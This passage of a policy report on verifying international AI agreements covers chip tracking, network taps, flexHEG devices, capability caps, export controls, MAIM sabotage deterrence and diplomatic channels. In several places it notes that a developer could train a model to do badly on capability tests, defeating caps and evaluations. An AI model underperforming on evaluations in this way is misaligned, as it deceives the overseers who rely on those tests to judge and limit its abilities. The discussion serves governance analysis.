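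Employees could help show how the chips are being used, since many of them work on large models. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its first Gemini models. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of their employer's declarations and meet the verifier regularly in private. The verifier could also interview staff and compare their answers. Both methods could start with little preparation, and limiting questions to an agreed list would protect most secrets.

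It is hard to say how well whistleblowers would expose secret AI projects. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and employees in an authoritarian state would risk much more by talking. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

### Checking the work itself

An inspector who walks through a data centre cannot see what the machines are computing. One solution is to repeat some of the work. The state under inspection provides its code, data and saved intermediate results, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments of a training run and compares the results with the saved ones.

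Since this material includes a company's most valuable secrets, the repetition would take place in a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the other side controls what leaves the building, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues note that human auditors could follow up suspicious results more flexibly than fixed tests, but would leave knowing more of the secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses physically isolating auditors who volunteer for this. AI auditors might eventually do the job, since their operators could wipe their memories afterwards.

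It is also difficult to repeat AI work exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different answers each time. A verifier who allows for these differences may also accept small lies. This problem is shrinking. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software that makes its model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Repeating the declared work can confirm that it was done, but to show that the chips did nothing else, the verifier has to account for their time. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose that power meters and other sensors let the verifier account for 95 percent of them. At the speed assumed above, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations, which would exceed the lowest proposed limit but not a limit of 10^25. With a million chips, the same 5 percent is enough for about 5 ×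 10^25 operations a month, which would exceed both limits. Sensors that are accurate enough today may therefore be inadequate in a few years if the number of chips grows and their accuracy stays the same.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that reveals much less. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out only short pieces of text. A data centre could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. The verifier would need to inspect the cables but not any code.

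### Fingerprinting the traffic

A *network tap* is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap designed for the point where data enter and leave a data centre.

1. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a *hash*, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
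2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the data centre keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The data centre has to produce the matching data inside a guarded facility, which checks them against the declared work.

The verifier does not need to check many records. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 0.96), however many records there are.

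The design also deals with mistrust of the tap itself. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and neither has to trust a processor the other built.

Cankaya and colleagues simulated the system in software at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They had not yet built the hardware, but they expect that a small team could demonstrate it in only a few months, and other engineers have built similar components that run at full speed. A larger limitation is that the tap monitors only the links at the data centre's edge, so it can make the results of undeclared work hard to take out but cannot show that no such work took place inside.

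### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some AI chips already have a sealed area that runs only approved programs and signs the results, a feature called *confidential computing*. Two parties can use it to combine secret data without revealing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technology suits checks on a single chip but is not ready to certify a full frontier training run.

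It is also not secure enough to settle disputes between great powers. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind, both its own and a competitor's. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would keep the security equipment separate from the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about it. Thousands of these devices could combine their records to prove that a developer trained a model with fewer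 than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the model works. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can no longer vouch for anything. It could also block forbidden work. (See *Ways to correct or prevent a shift in the balance*.)

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs would work, but expect early versions to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Research on flexHEGs received $4.1 million in grants that year, which is very little for a device that would have to withstand a great power's intelligence services.

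### Inspecting one device in a thousand

A state might secretly alter some of these devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample, such as 1 finished device in 1,000, and testing it thoroughly, with detailed images of its circuits. If inspectors sample each device with probability p, and n of the devices are compromised, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is

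1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 63 percent. A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mistakenly describes it as the chance that inspectors sample none of them, which is actually (1 − p)^n, or 37 percent.

| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
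| 3,000 | 95% | 99.99% |

The chance that sampling catches a cheating state depends on how many devices the state has altered, and hardly at all on how many the factory makes. Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of altered devices for a secret training run, but does almost nothing against one that needs only a single altered device, which might be enough to steal a model.

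Inspectors also have to recognise a compromised device. If 1,000 devices have been altered and inspectors sample 1 in 1,000 of all devices, their chance of detecting the tampering is 63 percent with perfect tests, but 39 percent if the tests catch only half of the altered devices sampled. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering during design and manufacture, and recommends combining several. Aarne and Petrie propose placing observers from each bloc at the factory. They would also assign devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not arrange to receive the batch it had altered.

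### When several blocs distrust one another

Every state would worry that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design, just as experts have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

One remedy is for rivals to design the device together and make each side justify every choice, so that a feature with no good purpose stands out. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers cannot prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure. Engineers can check software and a processor's logical design more thoroughly after someone else has written them.

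States that cannot work together could duplicate the parts instead. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. Each bloc could also make its own enclosure, with one sitting inside the other. A country outside both blocs could trust the result if it believed the two would not collude. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

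This works best with two blocs, as they acknowledge. If five mutually suspicious powers each insisted on their own processor, the same arithmetic would give 25 percent. Reliability would suffer too. If 1 processor in 1,000 failed each year, about 2,000 of every million AI chips would lock up annually with two processors in every device, and about 5,000 with five. Each power could also shut down everyone's chips by making its own processors disagree. Multipolarity therefore makes joint design more attractive, although more governments would have to agree on the design.

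Choosing a verifier also becomes harder. States may trust an international body more than a rival, but it would take time to set up and would have no spies of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States to detect Chinese violations and on China to detect American ones. That is reasonable while the two are rivals, but it would fail if they agreed to overlook each other's violations.

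### How the methods compare

The table sets Baker and colleagues' six layers beside the two main ways of locating data centres and chips.

| Method | What goes in | What it can show | Who learns it | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Pictures of buildings and cooling equipment | Where large data centres are | Any state with access to the images | Low | In use |
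| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages | Possibly any violation | The state that collects it | High, with no agreed limit | In use, with uncertain results |
| Chip register and inspections | Ownership records, counts, camera footage | Where declared chips are | The verifier | Location and size of each cluster | Could start soon, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees' reports | Possibly any violation | The verifier | Low, if the rules are narrow | Could start soon |
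| Interviews | Employees' answers | Possibly any violation | The verifier | Low, if the questions are narrow | Could start soon |
| Sensors and repeated work | Power readings, records of the work | That declared work is genuine and takes up nearly all the chips' time | The verifier, perhaps only as pass or fail | Low, if the trusted cluster is secure | Needs research and trusted clusters |
| Network taps, including flexHEGs | Data moving between chips or out of the building | That the traffic matches the declared work | The verifier, as hashes or signed statements | Low, if the device is secure | Designs and simulations |
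| Security features in chips | Records that the chip signs | Which code and data produced a result | The verifier, as signed statements | Low, if the chip is secure | Pilots on a small scale |

The verification methods that could start soonest rely on people or on access to buildings, while those that promise to prove the most and reveal the least are still unfinished. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If so, they would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control. But a government has little reason to rely on such tools for its security until hostile experts have tried hard to break them.

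Combining imperfect methods could still make detection much more likely. In the earlier example of a large shift in power, peace required at least an 86 percent chance of detecting secret arming. Two independent methods that each have a 50 percent chance of detecting it give 75 percent together, and three give 87.5 percent, just enough. But the methods may not be independent. A government that can frighten its employees out of reporting a violation can probably also coach them for interviews. If those two methods always fail together, all three give only a 75 percent chance.

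### What stays hard to see

All these methods track chips, because chips are large and expensive, and few factories make them. Better algorithms leave no such physical evidence. If they halved each year the computing power needed for a given ability, a project that takes 10,000 H100s today would take 1,250 in three years, and satellites would probably miss it. States could lower the agreed limits, but they would then have to watch many more sites.

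Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training by training it further on particular skills or giving it tools and more time to work. This usually takes far less computing power than the main training. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would limit such additional training to 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in three days.

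Baker and colleagues' scheme does not cover small projects or many of the narrow military systems that matter on a battlefield, such as models that guide drones. A verifier who has access to a model may still misjudge it, because nobody has a reliable test for every dangerous ability, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

These gaps matter more for some agreements than for others. A ban on the largest training runs is a promising candidate for verification because breaking it takes an enormous number of chips. A promise to keep two countries' AI equally capable would be hard to verify, since counting chips misses differences in software.

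Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced AI systems, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. They do not expect it to hold back any particular ability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

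## Ways to correct or prevent a shift in the balance

Suppose that government B learns that the best AI models of its rival, A, are six months ahead of its own and that the gap is growing. If B progresses at five-sixths of A's speed, it will be eight months behind in a year and ten months behind in two years. With better monitoring, B would learn this sooner, but it would not catch up any faster. B could ask A to hold back, to share its models or to accept joint control over them. It could settle for a promise that A will not use its lead to threaten others, or it could threaten to sabotage A's projects. A could try to keep B behind by denying it chips.

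### Limits on what each state builds

Four of the seven balance-of-power guarantees that Aarne and Petrie describe would limit what states build or own. The simplest is a cap on training inputs, such as the size of a model or the number of operations used to train it. FlexHEGs could confirm that a state had kept to the cap, or could block larger jobs.

A cap at the size of A's largest training run would slow A more than B, because A would have to stop scaling up immediately while B could continue until it reached the same size. Both would still find better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table assumes that, without a cap, the computing power behind the best models would quadruple every year. It measures progress as growth in the product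 of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Share of progress that a cap would remove | Time until a model that takes 10^27 operations today takes only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 56% | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 38% | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 25% | 1.7 years |

A cap on inputs would therefore slow the race without stopping it, and states would have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities at today's level. A might also keep pulling ahead, because it could use its larger stock of chips to run AI systems that search for better algorithms. Aarne and Petrie point out that this feedback would continue under the cap.

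A cap on each state's total computing power would weaken the feedback. It would not require flexHEGs, since records of chip production and ownership could show whether a state had complied. The state with the most chips would lose the most. A cap at A's present total would allow B to catch up, but B would still have to make or buy the chips.

States could instead cap what their models can do, which is closer to what B fears. In a version that Petrie and colleagues discuss, the chips would test a model regularly during training and stop the training if the model scored above an agreed level. A would have to stop at that level and wait for B to reach it. The cap would fail if A could train its models to do badly on the tests. Even with working tests, A could run more copies of an equally good model if it had more chips.

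The last of the four limits would restrict armed forces, not AI. States would agree to keep their forces at roughly their present size and not, for example, build huge fleets of drones. Inspectors could count drones without looking inside an AI company, and A would keep the civilian benefits of its lead. If Fearon is right that even a brilliant AI-designed weapon needs factories and trained forces, the limit would give B some protection. But A might gain a military advantage without new hardware, through hacking, better strategy or persuasion. It could also convert civilian drones to military use, or let its economy grow so far ahead that it could later break the limit and build weapons much faster than B.

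### Sharing the best models

Another of Aarne and Petrie's guarantees is that the leader would give its rivals access to its best models, perhaps at a fair market price. With *controlled deployment*, A would send B an encrypted copy that ran only on approved chips in B's own data centres. B could use the model privately, without A being able to take it back, but could not remove its safeguards or extract its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

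The first transfer would cut B's lag in the models it could use from six months to almost nothing. B would still lag in building models, and might fall further behind if its developers lost their customers to A's model. B would depend on A to keep sharing, and might also worry about hidden instructions in a model whose weights it could not examine.

A would give up its exclusive use of the model, and B could also distil the model without A detecting it. A would also be tempted to keep its newest model for its own researchers. If it shared each model three months late, it would keep half of its present lead, including the part most useful for building the next model.

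FlexHEGs could in principle refuse to run a new model until its developer had shared it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold a copy, so they expect governments to rely on ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure instead. With several great powers, someone would also have to decide who gets access. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run. If one recipient broke the protection on its copy, the model could spread to states and groups with very little computing power.

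### Vetoes and a joint project

Joint control could be a veto. In Aarne and Petrie's simplest version, AI chips would need a licence to operate, and each bloc of states could disable much of the others' computing power by withholding licences. If licences lasted three months, B could stop A's chips within that time. A would presumably do the same to B, so the gap between them would stay the same. B would still gain bargaining power, because A would have more to lose from a shutdown and might agree to slow down or share its models.

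A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of training run, or much larger uses of existing models. Hospitals and banks could then keep running their AI systems during a dispute, but this is technically harder because the chips would have to detect which jobs were new.

Vetoes block more proposals as the number of powers grows. If each power independently vetoes one in ten of the training runs that others propose, 90 percent of proposals go ahead with two powers, but only 66 percent with five. Majority voting would reduce the deadlock, but a power that others could outvote would lose the protection that made the veto attractive.

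A state that wanted to escape the veto would have to make or obtain chips without the devices. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so this would take time, during which the other states could respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might keep production spread out on purpose, so that none could leave the arrangement quickly.

The most ambitious guarantee would put all frontier AI development into one shared international project. Members would see the work directly, so they would not need inspections that might expose national secrets, but they would still have to check that nobody was running a secret project outside it. B would catch up as soon as it joined, while A would give up its lead. A's companies would lose the most valuable part of their business and would surely resist. Aarne and Petrie call the project "a significant political ask",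 but think something like it could grow out of sharing or vetoes. Some of the rivalry would also move inside the project, where members would compete over staff, votes and early access to the results, and any member that left would take knowledge with it.

### Why the leader prefers a narrower promise

A sovereignty guarantee would ask less of A, which could continue to develop AI as fast as it liked.

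A could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The ABM Treaty is a precedent for foreseeable technologies, such as advanced missile defences. The promise is much harder to check for technologies that nobody has thought of yet, because B would have to monitor A's whole research system. Alternatively, A could promise not to use powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack. This would also protect states without nuclear weapons, but the same drone can be used for defence or attack. Aarne and Petrie imagine drones with a verifiable commitment to refuse offensive missions, and rank the idea among the most speculative in their report.

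Timing explains much of the disagreement between leaders and laggards. B still has military and economic leverage. If it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and a new kind of weapon appears in five years, then at the rates in the example B will be 16 months behind by that point, with a weaker economy and less to bargain with. So B has good reason to ask for a balance-of-power guarantee now, while A has good reason to offer anything else B will accept.

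Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out when B should believe A's promise. An aggressive government would gain V by exploiting overwhelming superiority and lose m by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 100 and m is 20, it breaks the promise for a net gain of 80.

Losses that A accepts in advance do not solve the problem. Suppose A gives up 20 to make some peaceful gesture. An aggressive government would gladly accept this loss to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, and it would still gain 100 afterwards by exploiting its superiority. B therefore cannot tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces. Patell and Guest put more hope in penalties that A would suffer only if it broke its word.

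- A could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. If A attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy them. The arrangement could last indefinitely, because A would not need the chips back to benefit from them. A might be strong enough to recapture them, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.
- A could fit its weapons with locks that open only after an enemy attack. B would need to know that the locks covered most of A's arsenal and that A could not fool them by faking an attack.
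- Some of A's data centres or weapons could shut down automatically if it struck first. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had a similar structure, because United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. They also discuss milder steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Each would be weak alone, and new rules for AI-designed weapons might alarm B by making such weapons seem close. Several together might still reassure B if it doubts that a six-month lead can produce overwhelming superiority.

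### Keeping the rival behind

American policy on AI chips has mostly aimed to prevent parity with China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. A year later it tightened the rules to close loopholes, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The first rules depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a manufacturer could keep selling a chip by slowing its connection. The new rules used a chip's performance relative to its area, and required licences for sales to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China.

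Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. That month the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and divided countries into tiers.

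The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, risked violating American export law. The United States was now discouraging the use of Chinese substitutes as well as restricting its own chips. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that China's commerce ministry used those words to describe the warning and said that it deprived other countries of the right to develop their own technology.

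The United States has also used its export controls as bargaining chips. In September 2025 it extended them to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In November, after trade talks with China, it suspended this rule for a year, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). A government that trades controls for concessions cannot also use them to keep a technological gap at a chosen size.

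### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to restrict remote access to chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that earlier controls restricted sales to Chinese companies but still let them use the same chips remotely from data centres elsewhere. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power.

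VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, equivalent to roughly 760 older H100s. At the speed assumed in the last section, those chips would take 38 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than a century to perform 10^27. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to serve customers or train a small model, but far too few to train a frontier model.

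The company cannot easily get round the limit by splitting its work. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share a workload count together, and that the rule can cover chips already installed if their owner later rents them to a Chinese customer. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Existing arrangements have 90 days to comply. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials will decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

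Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (*US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, The Business Times, 2026). If China lost all the rented capacity and could not replace it, the American advantage in computing power would become 1.5 times as large. If the computing power behind the best models quadruples every year, a developer that loses a third of its own is set back by about three and a half months. In the example, B's lag would grow from six months to nine and a half.

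### Whether denial works, and what a lead is for

The evidence is mixed on whether controls widen the gap. After four years of controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones by most comparisons. But the controls may have prevented China from catching up, and China is much further behind in computing power.

Controls can also encourage substitutes. The day after the United States announced the new rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by up to 6.5 and 6.8 percent, while those of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt the companies that use chips and help those that make them. Both could happen, in which case China could fall further behind for a few years and then become a more independent rival. But one day's share prices are evidence only of what investors expected, and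 nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls.

Supporters of the controls think the risk is worth taking. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said the rule would protect American leadership in the race for superintelligence, VOA reports. A clear lead may also deter a challenge, and in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues it lets the leader take more precautions.

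Dario Amodei connects the case for a lead with the case for slowing down. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A lead makes slowing down less risky. If A halved its speed and B maintained its own, B would need 18 months to close a six-month gap. If chip controls had first widened the gap to nine and a half months, B would need more than 28 months, and A could spend the extra time on safety research.

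This works only if A slows down, which B has no reason to expect. Denial can also make the global cooperation Amodei wants harder to achieve. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its laws to other countries' business, as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

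China has some leverage of its own because it supplies gallium, germanium and antimony, and it had suspended its ban on exporting them to the United States only until later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The two presidents met in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and Global Times (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they had not settled the dispute over chips. The chip rule had therefore not ended cooperation on safety, but China had not yet decided how to retaliate.

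### Threatened sabotage

B might be able to hold A back without A's consent and without matching A's strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. It argues that if A built an AI far more powerful than B's, B would be in danger whether A kept control of the AI, and could use it against B, or lost control of it, which would endanger everyone. B would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and A would not attempt it because it would expect B to do this.

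The argument requires B to see a dangerous project in time, be able to disable it, and prefer the risk of retaliation to the risk of doing nothing. A must also believe that B meets these conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough capacity to sabotage them. It describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and corrupting a model during training to destroying data centres or chip factories. The precedents it cites include the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of how the United States or China would react.

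It is unclear whether a six-month lead should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but a government would have to decide what counts as large. Estimates of DeepSeek's lag in April 2026 ranged from two months to eight, depending on the tests. B could wait until A's systems could automate AI research, but that would be harder to detect from outside. Barnett points out that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a particular system could drive the development of a catastrophically dangerous one. If A and B set the threshold in different places, A could cross B's without meaning to.

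Even a successful attack would do little to correct the imbalance. To catch up, B would have to stop A's work completely for a little over seven months. Once A resumed at its old speed, it would pull ahead again, so B would have to stop it for another two months every year to stay level. A would also learn from each attack how to protect itself.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees a benefit in deterrence, because two states holding each other back would both slow down. But it also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centre might start a nuclear war. Governments already have good reasons to protect their AI projects, including the fear of theft. Following Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the American AI industry harder to cripple would therefore remove the milder threats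 on which MAIM depends.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. That answers the objection only as long as the milder attacks work. In a later defence of deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility that states could build trust deliberately. Deterrence might be B's only remaining option if B were certain that A was about to become dominant and meant to use its power. But a six-month lead on a set of tests is poor evidence for either belief.

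### Several states with the power to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the danger with an American project and a Chinese response. With more great powers, a government that wanted to dominate would have to protect its project from all of them, which might discourage it from trying. But each rival might also leave it to the others to stop the project.

Suppose that stopping A is worth 10 to each rival, and any rival that attacks loses 2. If B is the only rival, it always attacks. If B and C are both rivals and decide at the same time, each can gain 8 for certain by attacking, or wait and gain 10 only if the other attacks. They are indifferent between these options when each attacks 80 percent of the time, so there is a 4 percent chance that neither does.

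More powers also create more opportunities for mistakes, because each has to watch all the others. The last column of the table assumes that each government has a 1 percent chance every year of attacking any given rival by mistake.

| Great powers | Chance that nobody stops a real bid for dominance | Watchers and targets, counted as ordered pairs | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
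|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 6 | 6% |
| 5 | 12% | 20 | 18% |

Judging by these invented numbers, deterrence by sabotage could become less reliable and more accident-prone as powers are added. Rivals could make it more reliable by agreeing in advance to share the burden. Accidents would be harder to prevent, especially because a covert attack leaves more suspects when there are more powers. For example, C could sabotage A in the hope that A would blame B.

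A third power could also gain from a fight between the other two. Suppose C is ten months behind A and moves at B's speed. If A and B stopped each other's work for a year, C would catch up with A. B might therefore hesitate to attack A unless it could hold C back as well.

### How long the choices stay open

Like the laggard's leverage, governments' ability to restrain AI may fade with time. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI could still do so through an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size, moves large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restricts research that would let developers evade the ban.

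He lists 15 developments that could make this infeasible and judges how easily governments could undo each one. Four are reversible, including states refusing inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading to places where nobody tracks them. The remaining five would be almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that need much less computing power, and the creation, release or independent spread of catastrophically dangerous models.

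Creating such a model matters even if nobody releases it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a developer makes many copies during training. If A deleted a dangerous model, it would have no way to prove to B that every copy was gone. A cap on capabilities would therefore protect B much better if the two governments agreed on it before A trained a model above the cap.

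Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. This follows if, as he believes, restraint is likely to be needed and the early steps require little sacrifice. Governments that doubt either premise will find the argument less convincing, but they may still have reason to track chips, since doing so would also help them enforce export controls and measure the balance of power.

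Multipolarity complicates the timing of an agreement. Barnett thinks the United States and China could plausibly build one today and bring in their allies. If AI development spreads to more countries, or more states stop aligning with either side, more governments will have to consent. States that hope to make AI multipolar could gain influence over such an agreement but also make it less likely.

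Export controls could make computing power easier or harder to monitor. Barnett wants governments to restrict the spread of chip-making equipment, because a few known factories are easier to monitor than many. He also prefers renting out computing power from large data centres to selling chips to small buyers, since rented chips stay where inspectors can find them. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power. If they turn to Chinese chips instead, more of the world's computing power will come from factories and data centres that the United States cannot easily track.

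## Talks and warning channels between the powers

Governments must talk to agree on a cap or a veto, and after they agree, one of them will eventually see something that looks like cheating. Great powers have handled such suspicions through regular consultation, as in the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, and through direct emergency links, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. In late 2026, the United States and China began to build limited versions of both for AI.

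### What talking adds to monitoring

In 1973, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the SALT I interim agreement. The two governments had just set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss such questions in private at least twice a year. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were launch-control posts. The Americans kept watching, found evidence that supported this, and eventually dropped the matter.

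The large-shift example from Debs and Monteiro's model illustrates how such an explanation can prevent an attack. In the example, D attacks if it thinks there is at least a 42 percent chance that T is secretly arming. Suppose a satellite photograph raises D's estimate to 50 percent, and D asks for an explanation before acting. An innocent T can produce convincing records 90 percent of the time, and a guilty T can fake them 30 percent of the time. If the records convince D, its estimate falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 25 percent, and it does not attack. If they do not, its estimate rises to almost 88 percent.

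In this example, asking first spares an innocent T nine times out of ten, but lets a guilty one escape three times out of ten. If a guilty T could fake the records more than about 64 percent of the time, even a convincing explanation would leave D's estimate above 42 percent. Talks therefore work best alongside monitoring that makes lies hard to sustain. The Soviet government said its radar near Krasnoyarsk was for tracking spacecraft, but the Americans did not believe this because the radar's position and direction suited missile warning much better.

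Consultation also lets governments agree in advance which events should worry them. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other side, so that each would expect launches that might otherwise have looked like an attack.

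Regular meetings also make small corrections easier. Soviet officials complained to the commission that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States modified the shelters. Neither government had to threaten the other or admit a violation in public.

### The Concert of Europe

In November 1815, after defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to meet at fixed intervals to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. They admitted France in 1818. Historians call the resulting system the *Concert of Europe*. It had no headquarters or staff, and its most important rules were unwritten:

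- The great powers settled major questions together, and smaller states had little say.
- No power took territory in Europe without the others' consent.
- The others tried not to humiliate any great power, even when it was in the minority.

At a joint meeting, each of the five powers could hear what the others promised one another, which would not have been possible in ten separate bilateral talks.

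The fixed meetings lasted only until 1822. Russia, Austria and Prussia wanted a general right to suppress revolutions, and Britain refused. After that, the powers held conferences when a crisis required one, and the most successful dealt with Belgium.

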